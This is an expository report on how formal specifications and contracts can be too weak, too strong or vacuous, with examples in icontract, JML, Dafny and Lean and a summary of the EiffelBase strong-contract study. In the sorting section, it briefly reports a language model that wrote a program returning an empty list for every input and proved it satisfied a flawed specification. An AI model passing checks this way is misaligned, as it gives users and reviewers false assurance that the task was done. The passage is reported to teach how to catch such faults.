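# Weak specifications that a wrong program can satisfy

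## Specifications and the programs they allow

A specification is a checkable statement of which inputs a program must handle and which results are acceptable. Programmers write specifications so that a tool or another person can decide whether a program does its job without trusting its author. The check covers only what the specification states, so a wrong program can pass if the specification allows results that nobody wanted. This problem is as old as program verification, but it has become more pressing since language models began to write programs, specifications and proofs in bulk.

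### Contracts and the Hoare triple

For a single function, the usual form of specification is a contract, which consists of two conditions. The precondition is what must hold of the input before the call. The postcondition is what must hold afterwards, of the result and of anything the function has changed. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, use a function that finds the largest number in a list. Its contract looks like this:

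```
find_max(a)
  precondition:   a has at least one element
  postcondition:  the result r is in a, and r ≥ x for every x in a
```

The postcondition needs both halves, because without the first a program could return a billion for any list of small numbers, and without the second it could return any element of the list.

In *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992), Bertrand Meyer, who built the programming language Eiffel around contracts, explained them with the example of a Paris courier service. The client hands over a package of at most five kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the package is too heavy or the client has not paid, the courier owes nothing. Meyer applied the same rule to software, so a function has no obligation when its precondition fails. `find_max` may return 0, crash or run forever on an empty list without breaching its contract.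 Meyer treats a missing clause as the condition "true", which every state satisfies, so a contract with no postcondition allows any result.

The notation behind this is older. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced what programmers now call the Hoare triple, today usually written

{P} C {Q}

where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. In words: if P holds before C starts, and C finishes, then Q holds when it finishes. The proviso about finishing is easy to overlook. Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and he proved that at the end x = r + y × q, with the remainder r smaller than y. He called this a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. When y is 0, the loop subtracts zero forever and the program never returns, yet the triple is still true. Showing that a program terminates is a separate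 job.

### Allowed pairs and intended pairs

A contract also describes a set, S, of all the input-output pairs (x, y) that it allows. *SpecRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write specifications, includes a pair in S when P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y), meaning that the input fails the precondition or the output meets the postcondition. For `find_max`, S contains ([3, 8, 5], 8) but not ([3, 8, 5], 3). It also contains every pair whose input is the empty list, such as ([], 0) and ([], 17), because the contract doesn't restrict the output for that input. If a program changes stored data, the input includes the state before the call and the output includes the state after it.

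A program also has a set of pairs, containing every (x, y) such that the program returns y when started on x. The program satisfies the specification when this set lies inside S. The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} expresses the same condition, since it holds exactly when C never produces a pair outside S. *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (Meyer and Weber, 2025) treats programs and specifications as the same kind of object, a relation between states together with a set of permitted starting states, and defines correctness through subset relations alone. The theory covers programs that take an input and deliver an output, but not programs that run continuously, such as operating systems. Describing programs as sets of pairs has the same limit.

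A third set, I, represents the intended behaviour. It contains every input-output pair that the author or user would accept, including every possible output for inputs they do not care about. The terms for judging a specification describe how S compares with I, except for the last two, which describe S itself.

| Term | In sets | Example for `find_max` |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | S contains a pair outside I | "r is in a": accepts a program that returns the smallest element |
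| Too strong | I contains a pair outside S | "r is greater than every other entry": rejects 7 for [7, 7] |
| Faithful | S = I | the full contract above |
| Underdetermined | S allows several outputs for some valid input | "r is in a": allows 3, 5 and 8 for [3, 8, 5] |
| Vacuous | S contains every pair, so the program is irrelevant | postcondition "true", or a precondition that no list meets |

A specification can be both too weak and too strong. For a program that should return the largest element of a list a, the specification "the result r is the first element of a" is too weak because it accepts the wrong answer 3 for the list [3, 8, 5], and too strong because it rejects the correct answer, 8.

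Underdetermination is often deliberate. *Programming Without Refining* (2018) contains a specification over the natural numbers that allows a program starting with s to finish with any value s′ such that s² ≤ s′ ≤ s³. A program that starts with 2 may finish with any number from 4 to 8, so squaring and cubing are both correct. Whether such freedom is a fault depends on what the user wants. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of searching a sorted list for a number k. The candidate specification requires only that the returned position hold k. For the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20, it allows positions 1, 2 and 3, counting from zero. This specification would be faithful if the user wanted any occurrence, but it is too weak here because the task asked for the leftmost one.

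A specification can also be partly vacuous. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) describe a draft specification for a function that decides whether a list is a rotated sorted list. The result was meant to be true if and only if the list has that form, but the postcondition required only that if the result is true, the list has that form. An implication with a false premise always holds, so a program that returns false for every list satisfies the postcondition.

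### Stronger and weaker specifications

Two specifications for the same function can often be ranked without any program in view. Hoare's "rules of consequence" supply the ranking. If a program establishes Q, it also establishes everything that Q implies. If P is enough for the program to work, so is any condition that implies P. Together:

if P′ ⇒ P and Q ⇒ Q′, then {P} C {Q} implies {P′} C {Q′}.

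Weakening the postcondition or strengthening the precondition never rules out a program that passed before, because each change can only add pairs to S. A weaker postcondition allows more outputs for inputs the contract already covers. A stronger precondition removes inputs from the contract's coverage, and any output is then acceptable for those inputs. For example, if the precondition of `find_max` required exactly one element, a program that returns the first element would satisfy the full postcondition, even though it can return the wrong answer for longer lists.

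Strengthening a precondition thus makes a contract easier for a program to satisfy, while strengthening a postcondition makes it harder, and people regularly get this wrong. Gotshalks (2009), in lecture slides on contracts, compares it to job hunting. Someone who wants an easy job looks for a strong precondition, because that leaves few cases to handle, while an employer who wants the most work from the same person looks for a weak one.

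The vacuous specifications, which every program satisfies, are at the bottom of the order. The contract with precondition "true" and postcondition "false" is at the top. It covers every input and allows no output, so a program that ever returns cannot satisfy it, though a program that loops forever does under Hoare's reading. Meyer and Weber call this contract *Infeasible*.

When a check fails, the programmer can either repair the program or weaken the contract, and weakening the contract enough will always make the check pass.

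### "Sound" and "complete"

Much of the literature describes these faults using the words "sound" and "complete", but different papers give them opposite meanings. For Agarwal and colleagues, a sound specification accepts no wrong pair and a complete one accepts every right pair. In Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026), a sound specification does not reject valid implementations, and a complete one rejects incorrect ones. *SpecRL* uses the words in the same direction as Lahiri, but measures the specification against a given program instead of the user's intent. The postcondition "true" is therefore complete but unsound by Agarwal and colleagues' definitions, and sound but incomplete by Lahiri's.

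Papers that agree about postconditions can still disagree about preconditions. In the search task above, one faulty specification requires a strictly increasing list, which excludes valid lists with repeated numbers. Agarwal and colleagues call that precondition incomplete because it excludes valid inputs. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sound contract as one at least as strong as a trusted reference contract. By that definition, the same fault makes the contract unsound, because a program may do anything on the excluded lists.

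Some authors use "correct" instead of "sound". *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) calls a postcondition correct if correct code never violates it, and complete to the extent that it catches defective code. *Spec-Harness* (2026) makes a similar distinction, under which a vacuous postcondition scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.0 for completeness. A reader who saw only the correctness score would be badly misled. From here on, this report replaces both disputed words with "too weak" and "too strong", which are harder to misread.

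### Three ways of checking

A run-time check evaluates the contract on actual calls. The conditions can be ordinary code. Prasetya and colleagues write them as Python functions that return true or false. For Meyer, a violated precondition is a bug in the caller, and a violated postcondition is a bug in the function. The method checks only the calls that happen, and it slows each one. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalls his surprise, on joining Microsoft, at finding programmers using such conditions to catch errors during overnight tests. They removed the slower ones before delivering the code to customers.

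In property-based testing, code called a generator produces inputs instead of taking them from real calls. The testing tool runs the program on the inputs that meet the precondition and evaluates the postcondition each time. This tests far more inputs than a person would write down, but still finitely many. As Lahiri notes, passing every test does not guarantee correctness on inputs outside the test set.

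A proof covers all valid inputs. A verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, translates the program and its contract into logical formulas that, if true, imply that the program meets the contract. It then tries to prove them. Feng and colleagues show this for a short program that decides whether a number n is *not* prime by trying divisors i for as long as i² ≤ n. Because the program contains a loop, the verifier also needs loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass. One of them links the program's yes-or-no flag to whether any number from 2 up to the current i has divided n. Their tool produced 15 formulas and proved 14 automatically. The last formula stated that a number is prime exactly when nothing between 2 and its integer square root divides it. This fact of number theory needed a separate proof, which a person or an AI prover can write.

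Run-time checks, generated tests and proofs all miss errors that the specification allows. Suppose the postcondition is only "r is in a", and the program returns the smallest element of a. The run-time check passes on every call, and a test generator never finds a failure, however long it runs. The proof also succeeds, because the smallest element of a non-empty list is in the list. A proof covers the lists that nobody tested, but it doesn't show that membership in the list was the right property to prove.

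*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that the model Claude Opus 4.5, in separate attempts, wrote a weak, an overly strong and a correct postcondition for one method. Dafny verified the method against all three. Test cases with known expected results exposed the two faulty versions, because they carried information about the intended behaviour that the proofs did not use. In 2009 Hoare similarly called it his "basic mistake" to have set proof up in opposition to testing, and he warned that "verification cannot protect against errors in the specification itself".

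### Why someone has to state the intent

No algorithm can establish that a specification S matches the user's intent I, as Lahiri (2024) explains in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*. A machine can check a program against a specification because both are formal, but intent is expressed in natural language or stays in the user's head. If a tool could compare S with I directly, weak specifications would no longer be a problem.

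In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri considers the ambiguous instruction to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Under one reading, the program keeps one copy of each number, so [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4]. Under another, it drops every number that occurs more than once and returns [1, 3, 4]. Each reading has a precise postcondition, and a verifier would certify a program that satisfies it, but neither the code nor the proof shows which reading the user meant.

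The user can settle it by approving an example, writing tests or supplying a reference specification. Each of these puts part of I into a form that a machine can compare. But each is also another specification, and it can be wrong too. In a collection of Dafny problems that Lahiri examined in 2024, someone copying test cases had entered 25 as the cube of 5, so a specification that human reviewers had labelled strong failed the check. Feng and colleagues found defects in roughly 10% of the reference specifications in two benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER.

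## Postconditions that accept wrong outputs

Postconditions are most often too weak because they leave something out. What they state about the right answer is true, but it isn't enough to rule out wrong ones. Sorting is a clear example because everyone agrees on what the correct output is.

### Sorting [3, 1, 2, 3]

The correct output is [1, 2, 3, 3]. The table lists five attempts at a postcondition. Its last column counts the outputs each one accepts for this input when entries are limited to 0, 1, 2 and 3. If entries could be any integer, the first three would accept infinitely many outputs.

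| Postcondition | A wrong output it accepts | Outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Same length as the input | [3, 1, 2, 3] | 256 |
| In order | [] | no limit, as the list can have any length |
| In order, same length | [0, 0, 0, 0] | 35 |
| In order, same length, same set of values | [1, 1, 2, 3] | 3 |
| In order, a rearrangement of the input | none | 1 |

The first postcondition accepts a program that returns its input unchanged and, as Prasetya and colleagues point out, one that sorts the list in the wrong direction. The second accepts the empty list, because "in order" is a condition on neighbouring entries and an empty list has none. Joining the two conditions excludes all of these outputs but still doesn't relate the output's values to the input's, so four zeros pass. The fourth postcondition compares the values as sets, which don't record how often a value occurs, so a program can replace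 one of the 3s with a second 1. A rearrangement must contain each value exactly as often as the input does, and only one of the input's 12 different rearrangements is in order.

Variants of sorting need their own clauses. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) gives a postcondition for a function that sorts only the entries at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on. The output must be a rearrangement of the input, the entries at all other positions must stay where they were, and the entries at the chosen positions must be in order. For [5, 6, 3, 4], the correct output is [4, 6, 3, 5]. Without the first clause, the postcondition would also accept [0, 6, 3, 0]. Without the second, it would accept [3, 4, 5, 6], and without the third, it would accept the unchanged input.

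Conditions on how often a value occurs are easy to get wrong. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, describe a specification for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. The result must be in order, and for every x:

x is in the result ⇔ (x is in the input, and x occurs exactly once in the result)

A language model wrote a program that returns the empty list for every input, and proved that it satisfies its specification. The specification requires that a value x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. If the result is empty, both sides are false for every x, since x occurs zero times. The specification was presumably meant to require that the result has the same values as the input and, separately, that each of them occurs once. As written, it allows the program to leave out any value. In the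 accompanying test case the expected answer is [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123], and the specification also accepts the 63 shorter lists made by deleting entries from it.

### Sorting records

"In order and a rearrangement" settles the output for plain numbers because two equal numbers are interchangeable, but records with equal keys are not. Suppose a program sorts these bookings by their number:

(3, Ann), (1, Bo), (2, Cy), (3, Di)

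Two outputs satisfy the postcondition, one with Ann before Di and one with Di before Ann. A *stable* sort keeps records with equal keys in their original order, so it puts Ann first. Stability matters if, for example, the list was in order of arrival and the number is a priority. To require it, the postcondition can state that for every key, the records with that key form the same list in the output as in the input. That clause makes the rearrangement clause redundant.

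*Djinnlang* (2026) presents a programming language in which a language model inside the compiler writes the code and a verifier checks it. Its sorting specification also requires the output to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input. To show that each input has only one correct output, the model must prove that ≤ is a total order on the elements, which requires that any two be comparable and that two different elements can't each be ≤ the other. The proof works for integers but fails for bookings compared by number, because Ann's and Di's bookings are different but each is ≤ the other. The verifier flags the problem.

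### Contracts as code

Programmers can write such postconditions next to the function they describe. In Python they can use the library icontract. As icontract's *Usage* page explains, `require` attaches a precondition to a function and `ensure` a postcondition. The condition is a small unnamed function (a "lambda") whose parameter `result` stands for the returned value. If the condition is false after a call, icontract raises an error that lists the values involved. The full sorting contract takes two lines:

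```python
@icontract.ensure(lambda result: all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:])))
@icontract.ensure(lambda xs, result: Counter(result) == Counter(xs))
def sort(xs): ...
```

The first line compares each entry with its successor. The second uses Python's `Counter`, which records how often each value occurs.

In the Java Modeling Language (JML), contracts are comments that begin with `//@`. A postcondition starts with `ensures`, `\result` is the returned value, `==>` means "implies" and `<==>` means "if and only if". The examples below use both notations.

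### Ranges and types in place of values

The commonest fault is to describe what sort of value comes back without fixing which value. *POSTCONDBENCH* contains this example, which a model wrote for a function that returns the distance between two points:

```python
@icontract.ensure(lambda result: isinstance(result, float))
@icontract.ensure(lambda result: result >= 0)
@icontract.ensure(lambda x, y, result: (result == 0) == (x == y))
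def distance(x, y): ...
```

Suppose the postcondition for a function that computes the distance between two points requires the result to be a floating-point number, to be non-negative, and to be zero exactly when the points coincide. Correct distances satisfy all three clauses, but so does the output of a faulty version that starts its running sum of squared differences at 1 instead of 0 whenever the points differ. For (0, 0) and (3, 4), the faulty version returns about 5.1 instead of 5.

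The benchmark's researchers examined 50 cases in which a postcondition held for the correct code but missed a deliberately inserted fault. In 78% of them, the postcondition constrained the returned value too loosely, often checking only special cases, types or coarse ranges. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these postconditions, so the percentage describes two models from 2025, not programmers in general. More than a third of the 50 cases involved a simple value such as a number, so complicated outputs don't fully explain the missed faults.

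A postcondition can also check only the length of the output, not its values. Bursuc and colleagues show a specification for convolution, a signal-processing operation that combines two lists of numbers. It requires only that the output have as many entries as the two inputs together, minus one, so a program that returns that many zeros satisfies it.

A postcondition can check a plausible mathematical property that is weaker than the one the task requires. One task in the benchmark of Agarwal and colleagues is to split the integers from l to r into pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. A model's postcondition required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even, which is necessary but not sufficient. For the integers 3 to 6, it accepts the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 divides both 3 and 6.

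### Missing "first" and "best" clauses

Other postconditions describe the right kind of answer but omit what makes one answer better than the rest. The leftmost search from the previous section is a small case. Here it is for icontract, with −1 as the answer if k isn't in the list:

```python
@icontract.ensure(lambda arr, k, result:
    k not in arr if result == -1
    else 0 <= result < len(arr) and arr[result] == k)
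def find_first(arr, k): ...
```

The missing clause is `k not in arr[:result]`, which means k doesn't occur before the returned position. For [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20, it rejects position 3 because the first three entries include a 20.

The range check in that contract is necessary because Python counts negative positions from the end of the list, so `arr[-4]` is also 20. Without `0 <= result`, the contract would accept −4 even with the missing clause added. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, has a rule against operations like this, which return a value when there should be no answer. Another example is subtraction on natural numbers in the proof language Lean, where 2 − 5 is 0.

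The same omission can occur in problems that call for the best of many candidates. In another of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks, the program must pick four sticks from a collection to form the rectangle with the smallest ratio of squared perimeter to area. One model's specification defined a helper function to compare two rectangles by this ratio but never used it, so the postcondition accepted any rectangle the sticks could form. On one input, it accepted a rectangle with sides of 9 and 15, which has a ratio of about 17.1, although the collection included four sticks of length 1, which give a ratio of 16.

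To guard against postconditions that accept wrong outputs, *AuXSpec* instructs its models to write two separate statements. The first describes what kind of object could be an answer, such as four of the given sticks that form a rectangle. The second describes what distinguishes the correct answer from others of that kind. For an optimum, the second statement has to cover every candidate, because a statement about the returned rectangle alone can't establish that it is the best. In this example, it must state that no rectangle the sticks can form has a lower score.

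### Implications and tautologies

An implication constrains the program only when its first half is true. jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages, has a method that checks whether an element on a page contains any block-level elements, such as paragraphs. *POSTCONDBENCH* reports a postcondition for it that amounts to this:

```java
//@ ensures el.firstElementChild() == null ==> !\result;
//@ ensures \result ==> el.firstElementChild() != null;
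```

The first line requires the answer "no" for an element with no children. The second requires an element with the answer "yes" to have a child, which is logically equivalent. Neither line restricts the answer for an element that has children, so a method that always answers "no" passes. The complete version makes the answer depend on whether some child is a block-level element or has an unknown tag.

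*VeriEquivBench* (2025) repaired a similar pair of clauses in an existing collection of Dafny programs, for a method that decides whether an array is sorted. One clause required the answer "sorted" if all entries are in order, and the other required some pair of entries to be out of order if the answer is "not sorted". Again, these are one condition written twice, so a method that answers "sorted" for every array satisfies both. The repair replaced them with a single "if and only if". The rotated-list specification in the previous section had the opposite implication, so it accepted a method that always returns false.

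At the extreme is the tautology, which no output can violate. Hardly anyone writes `ensures true` on purpose, though Bursuc and colleagues found it worth checking that models hadn't substituted it when translating specifications between languages. `len(result) >= 0` is as empty and looks more respectable. A clause can also turn into a tautology because of how the program works. The second line of the sorting contract compares `result` with `xs`, and icontract evaluates it after the call. Suppose `sort` overwrites `xs` with zeros and returns that same list. The clause then compares the list with itself, the zeros are in order, and the program passes. The remedy is to save a copy before the call:

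```python
@icontract.snapshot(lambda xs: xs[:])
@icontract.ensure(lambda OLD, result: Counter(result) == Counter(OLD.xs))
```

JML writes the earlier value as `\old(...)`. Changes to stored data cause further trouble, which the next section covers.

### Postconditions copied from the code

Someone who needs a postcondition for existing code can simply restate the code:

```python
@icontract.ensure(lambda year, result: result == (year % 4 == 0))
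def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

If the postcondition of a leap-year function only repeats the function's code, no test against it will ever fail, and a proof would succeed at once. But this function returns true for 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years. Prasetya and colleagues warn that specifications extracted from code may inherit its bugs, as this one does.

The example also shows that a specification can allow only one output for each input and still allow the wrong one. This contract allows exactly one answer for each year, but for 1900 it accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one, so it is both too weak and too strong. A postcondition for sorting in increasing order has the same defect if it requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input in decreasing order. For [3, 1, 2, 3], it allows only [3, 3, 2, 1].

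*AuXSpec* forbids copied postconditions, in which the result stands alone on the left of an equation whose right side computes it. It suggests covering the right side and checking whether anything still distinguishes a correct result. `is_leap` fails that test. The complete postcondition for `distance` in *POSTCONDBENCH*, which recomputes the square root of the summed squares and compares it with the result, also fails, even though it catches the fault that the three weaker clauses missed.

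The rule is therefore too strict as a general test of quality. The distance formula is the definition of distance, so an author can take it from a textbook without looking at the program, whereas the leap-year formula came from the program. A formula's origin matters more than its shape, but it isn't visible in the finished contract. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* gives an example in which a model that could see the code wrote a postcondition closer to the implementation than the human version was. A reviewer who sees such a resemblance has reason to check the postcondition against the task description.

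### Intended and accidental freedom

Some tasks allow more than one correct output for the same input. A route planner may return either of two equally short routes. If tasks A and B must both come before C, then A, B, C and B, A, C are both valid schedules (called topological orders). Contest problem statements often include the instruction "print any of them". In Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark, 489 of the 581 problems have a single correct output for every input, and the other 92 allow more than one for at least some inputs.

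A tool can sometimes detect freedom. The postcondition Q leaves none if, for every input x that meets the precondition,

Q(x, y) and Q(x, y′) together imply y = y′.

When a postcondition accepts two outputs for the same input, somebody has to decide whether both are fine. In the bookings example, it accepts both the list with Ann first and the list with Di first. A shop that serves people in order of arrival will reject one of these lists, so for the shop the postcondition is weaker than intended. A program that only needs the highest priority number can use either list.

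A postcondition can also be too strong, removing freedom that the author intended. For example, a postcondition that requires the same route a reference program found will reject any other shortest route. When Agarwal and colleagues tested ordinary programs, they used only problems with one correct output per input, because comparison with a stored answer may fail a program that returns a different valid one. A better postcondition for routes requires a valid route that is no longer than any other valid route, and accepts any of them if several tie.

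### An experiment with Eiffel's standard library

Full postconditions take effort, and the faults they catch might be rare. Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues (2012), in *What Good Are Strong Specifications?*, measured both the effort and the faults on EiffelBase, Eiffel's standard library of lists, sets, trees and other containers. The library already had contracts and had been in use for more than 20 years. The researchers took 21 of its classes, about 18,000 lines, and made a second version with the same code but much stronger postconditions and class invariants (conditions that must hold of an object between calls). They did not change the preconditions, except in 12 tree operations, where they ruled out calls that would create cycles.

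The method `merge_right` shows the difference. It inserts one list into another, just after a cursor. The original postcondition was:

```
count = old count + old other.count
index = old index
```

In words, the original postcondition requires the lengths to add up and the cursor to stay where it was. This is the "same length" postcondition again, in a library that people relied on. The stronger version treats the list as a mathematical sequence, which must consist of the old entries up to the cursor, then the inserted list, then the rest of the old entries. Testing against it showed that when the cursor was before the first entry, the method inserted the new list one place too late. Merging "un" into "fold" gave "funold" instead of "unfold". Both have six letters, so the original postcondition could not catch the bug.

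Other bugs had survived for similar reasons. A method that stores a value at a given position in an array, extending the array if necessary, sometimes failed to initialise one of the new entries in between, but its postcondition covered only the position that received the value. The equality test for sets treated sets with the same elements as different if the elements were stored in a different order, but its postcondition required only that equal sets have the same size and that equality be symmetric.

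The AutoTest tool then ran random tests on both versions for a total of 1,680 hours, generating nearly 87 million test cases. It tested each version of each class in 30 sessions of 80 minutes, using the same random seeds for both versions.

| | Original contracts | Strong contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults found | 48 | 103 |
| Found with this version only | 7 | 62 |
| Specification text relative to code | 0.20 | 0.46 |

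The two versions revealed 110 faults in all, 41 of which they had in common. The researchers reported all of them to Eiffel's developers, who confirmed 107 as bugs to be fixed. None of the seven faults that only the original contracts caught points to a weakness of strong postconditions. The new contracts missed four because their preconditions were stricter, two because another failure occurred earlier, and one because a function used in the new contracts accidentally repaired the object.

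More testing would not have made up for weaker contracts. After at most 20 minutes, depending on the class, a typical session with strong contracts had found more faults than a session with the original contracts found in the full 80 minutes. The exceptions were a few simple classes, where both versions found the same faults or none. The researchers describe the 62 additional faults as undetectable with the original contracts.

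### Cost and repetition

Prasetya and colleagues suspect that the main reason developers rarely write formal specifications is that their companies think it takes too much effort. In the Eiffel study, the work took about one person-month of writing and one person-week of preliminary testing. The text of the postconditions roughly doubled, but the number of clauses rose only from 985 to 1,066, so most of the work went into making each clause more detailed. The researchers reported finding about four defects per person-day. That figure seems to count all 103 faults, 41 of which the existing contracts would have found anyway. Counting only the 62 new ones gives between two and three a day, which is still little effort per fault for a library that many programs depend on.

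Projects that write their tests first commonly have 0.4 to 1.0 lines of test per line of code, and full correctness proofs need 1.5 to 9 elements of specification for each element of code. Strong contracts, at 0.46, are near the bottom of the first range. In a smaller and less favourable trial in C#, a bachelor's student spent eight hours learning the method and about 50 hours writing contracts for nine classes. The ratio there reached 0.9, largely because the C# notation is wordier. Testing found nine faults in the classes, but the original programmers never assessed those faults.

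Running the checks also takes time. Comparing two lists value by value can take about as long as sorting them. In the Eiffel experiment, the stronger checks caused no significant slowdown overall, possibly because random tests mostly create small data structures. Programs in daily use handle larger ones. icontract lets programmers mark time-consuming conditions as "slow" so that they run during development but not in the finished product.

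All of this evidence comes from containers, which suit full postconditions unusually well because a list or a set is close to a mathematical object. The researchers acknowledge that other kinds of software may be harder. Some postconditions are themselves small programs, and people writing them can make the same mistakes as people writing the code being checked. Of the 40 tasks that Prasetya and colleagues prepared, 17 had a reference postcondition with an explicit loop or recursion. They chose those tasks to cover a range of difficulty, so the share in everyday code could be quite different.

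Full postconditions for `merge_right` and for sorting do not merely repeat the program, contrary to the other complaint. The `merge_right` postcondition describes the result as three pieces of a sequence joined together, whereas the code has to relink cells in memory. EiffelBase has three implementations of lists, two linked and one array-based, and the same mathematical model fits all three. Similarly, "in order and a rearrangement" describes the result of every sorting algorithm without describing how any of them works.

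The complaint is stronger for `distance` and `is_leap`, since the shortest full postcondition is the formula that the program evaluates. Writing the formula twice will catch a later slip in the code, such as the sum that starts at 1, but it can't show that the author started from the wrong formula. A few answers from an independent source are better at catching that mistake. For example, a single test recording that 1900 was not a leap year would have exposed the fault in `is_leap` that its postcondition could not.

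## Inputs and effects that a contract leaves out

The faulty postconditions so far all concerned a function's return value. A contract can also be too weak because its precondition excludes inputs that the program should handle. And a program can satisfy a contract that specifies the return value exactly, yet still overwrite other data, take years to finish or leak a password.

### Preconditions that no input meets

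A contract allows an output y for an input x when P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y). An implication is false in only one of four cases:

| Precondition P(x) | Postcondition Q(x, y) | P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | **false** |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

A program can violate a contract only on an input that meets the precondition. If no such input exists, every program satisfies the contract. A verifier reaches the same result because it assumes the precondition before it reasons about the body, and it can prove any postcondition from a contradictory assumption, whatever the body does.

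*Vacuity*, a page in the manual for Certora's verifier for blockchain programs, gives the example of a rule that requires both x > y and y > x, then asserts `false`. By default, the tool reports the rule as verified because no values of x and y meet both conditions, so there is no counterexample.

Contradictions are harder to spot in practice. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a language model that translated a deliberately false algebraic claim into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics. Its assumptions about the completeness and ordering of the zeros contradicted each other. A translation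 back into ordinary language had passed as faithful, and the contradiction was found only when the proof was under review.

A contradictory precondition is hard to miss at run time because every call violates it. A verifier will also normally reject any code that calls the function. The contradiction is most likely to go unnoticed when someone verifies the function on its own, before other code calls it.

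### A precondition that is too narrow

A precondition can exclude ordinary inputs without excluding all of them. *Spec-Harness* gives an example for `changeCase`, a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this contract, here slightly rearranged:

```java
//@ requires 'A' <= c && c <= 'z';
//@ ensures 'a' <= c && c <= 'z' ==> 'A' <= \result && \result <= 'Z';
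char changeCase(char c)
```

Java compares characters by their numeric codes. The uppercase letters have codes 65 to 90, six symbols such as `[` and `_` come next, and the lowercase letters have codes 97 to 122. The precondition therefore allows 58 of the 65,536 possible values of `c`.

| Input | Intended result | What the contract allows |
|---|---|---|
| `b` | `B` | any capital letter |
| `B` | `b` | any character |
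| `_` | `_` | any character |
| `+` | `+` | anything, including a crash |

A method that always returns `A` satisfies this contract, although it is correct only for the input `a`. The verifier OpenJML was right to accept the contract for the real method, because that method does everything the contract requires.

The contract needs a stronger postcondition that specifies the exact result for small letters, capitals and everything else. It also needs a weaker precondition, and here the precondition can be removed entirely. Neither change is enough alone. The method could still turn `+` into `Q` if only the postcondition changed, and `B` into `Q` if only the precondition were removed.

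A narrow precondition can be reasonable if every caller passes a letter. Here, though, the code has separate branches for characters below `A` and above `z`, so its author evidently expected them. Verifying a caller that passes `+` would also expose the problem, because the verifier would report a precondition violation. Tests of the method alone are less likely to expose it, since a property-based test usually discards inputs that fail the precondition.

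The opposite fault, a precondition that admits too much, makes a contract too strong. In one programming problem that Agarwal and colleagues used, the input is a set of n rectangles, and the problem statement guarantees that at least n − 1 of them share a point. Two models wrote preconditions that checked each rectangle's coordinates but omitted this guarantee. The contract then covers sets of rectangles for which no correct answer exists, so even a correct program can't satisfy it. This fault blocks the proof, so somebody has to look into it, whereas a precondition that excludes too much makes the proof easier.

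### Asking the verifier to prove something false

A common test for contradictory assumptions is to add the statement `assert false` and run the verifier again. Verification should now fail. If it succeeds, either the assumptions before that statement contradict each other or the program can never reach the statement.

*KaPilot* (2026) builds this test into a system in which language models write contracts for Rust code. The system adds `false` as an extra postcondition and treats a contract as non-vacuous only if verification succeeds without that postcondition and fails with it. This catches contracts whose precondition is `false`. The equivalent test in *Beyond LLM Judge* replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the original proof still works, it did not depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

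A participant on the mailing list for Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs, points out that a check at the end of a function can't reveal a contradictory precondition if the tool doesn't analyse the function's body. The tools for SPARK, a language for safety-critical software, therefore test preconditions separately. They also look for postconditions that are always false and for code that can't run, including code after a loop. If nobody has proved that a loop ends, it might run forever, and a verifier could then prove anything about the code after it.

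*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the test can miss a contradiction, because a verifier may fail to prove `false` even when a proof exists. A single concrete input that meets the precondition does rule out a contradiction. But neither method would flag `changeCase`, because its precondition is consistent.

The test can also produce too many warnings to be useful. In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi (2025) ran an automated version on an industrial project and got 2,897 warnings. They compared it with a method that records which facts each proof uses. Dafny's solver proves a goal by showing that the assumptions contradict the goal's negation, and it can list the statements it used. If the negated goal isn't on the list, the assumptions contradict each other. This method gave 78 warnings on the same project, some about redundant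 rather than contradictory assumptions. It can also miss cases, because the solver sometimes lists statements it didn't need.

The same record can show that a proof never used a precondition. Dafny (2023) announced the feature with the example of a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range to search. The method had a precondition that the array be sorted but no postcondition, so Dafny had to prove only that the search never looks outside the array. That is also true of unsorted arrays, so Dafny warned that the precondition was unnecessary. Deleting it would silence the warning, but a programmer who wants to verify that the search returns the right result should add a postcondition instead.

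### Relying on unproved contracts

A contradiction can also enter a proof through an unproved contract. Programmers often have to assume such contracts for outside libraries and for functions they haven't written yet.

Tomb and Joshi give the example of a function `Find`, which is supposed to return the position i of a value x in a list. Its assumed postcondition is

beg < i < end, and the entry at position i is x

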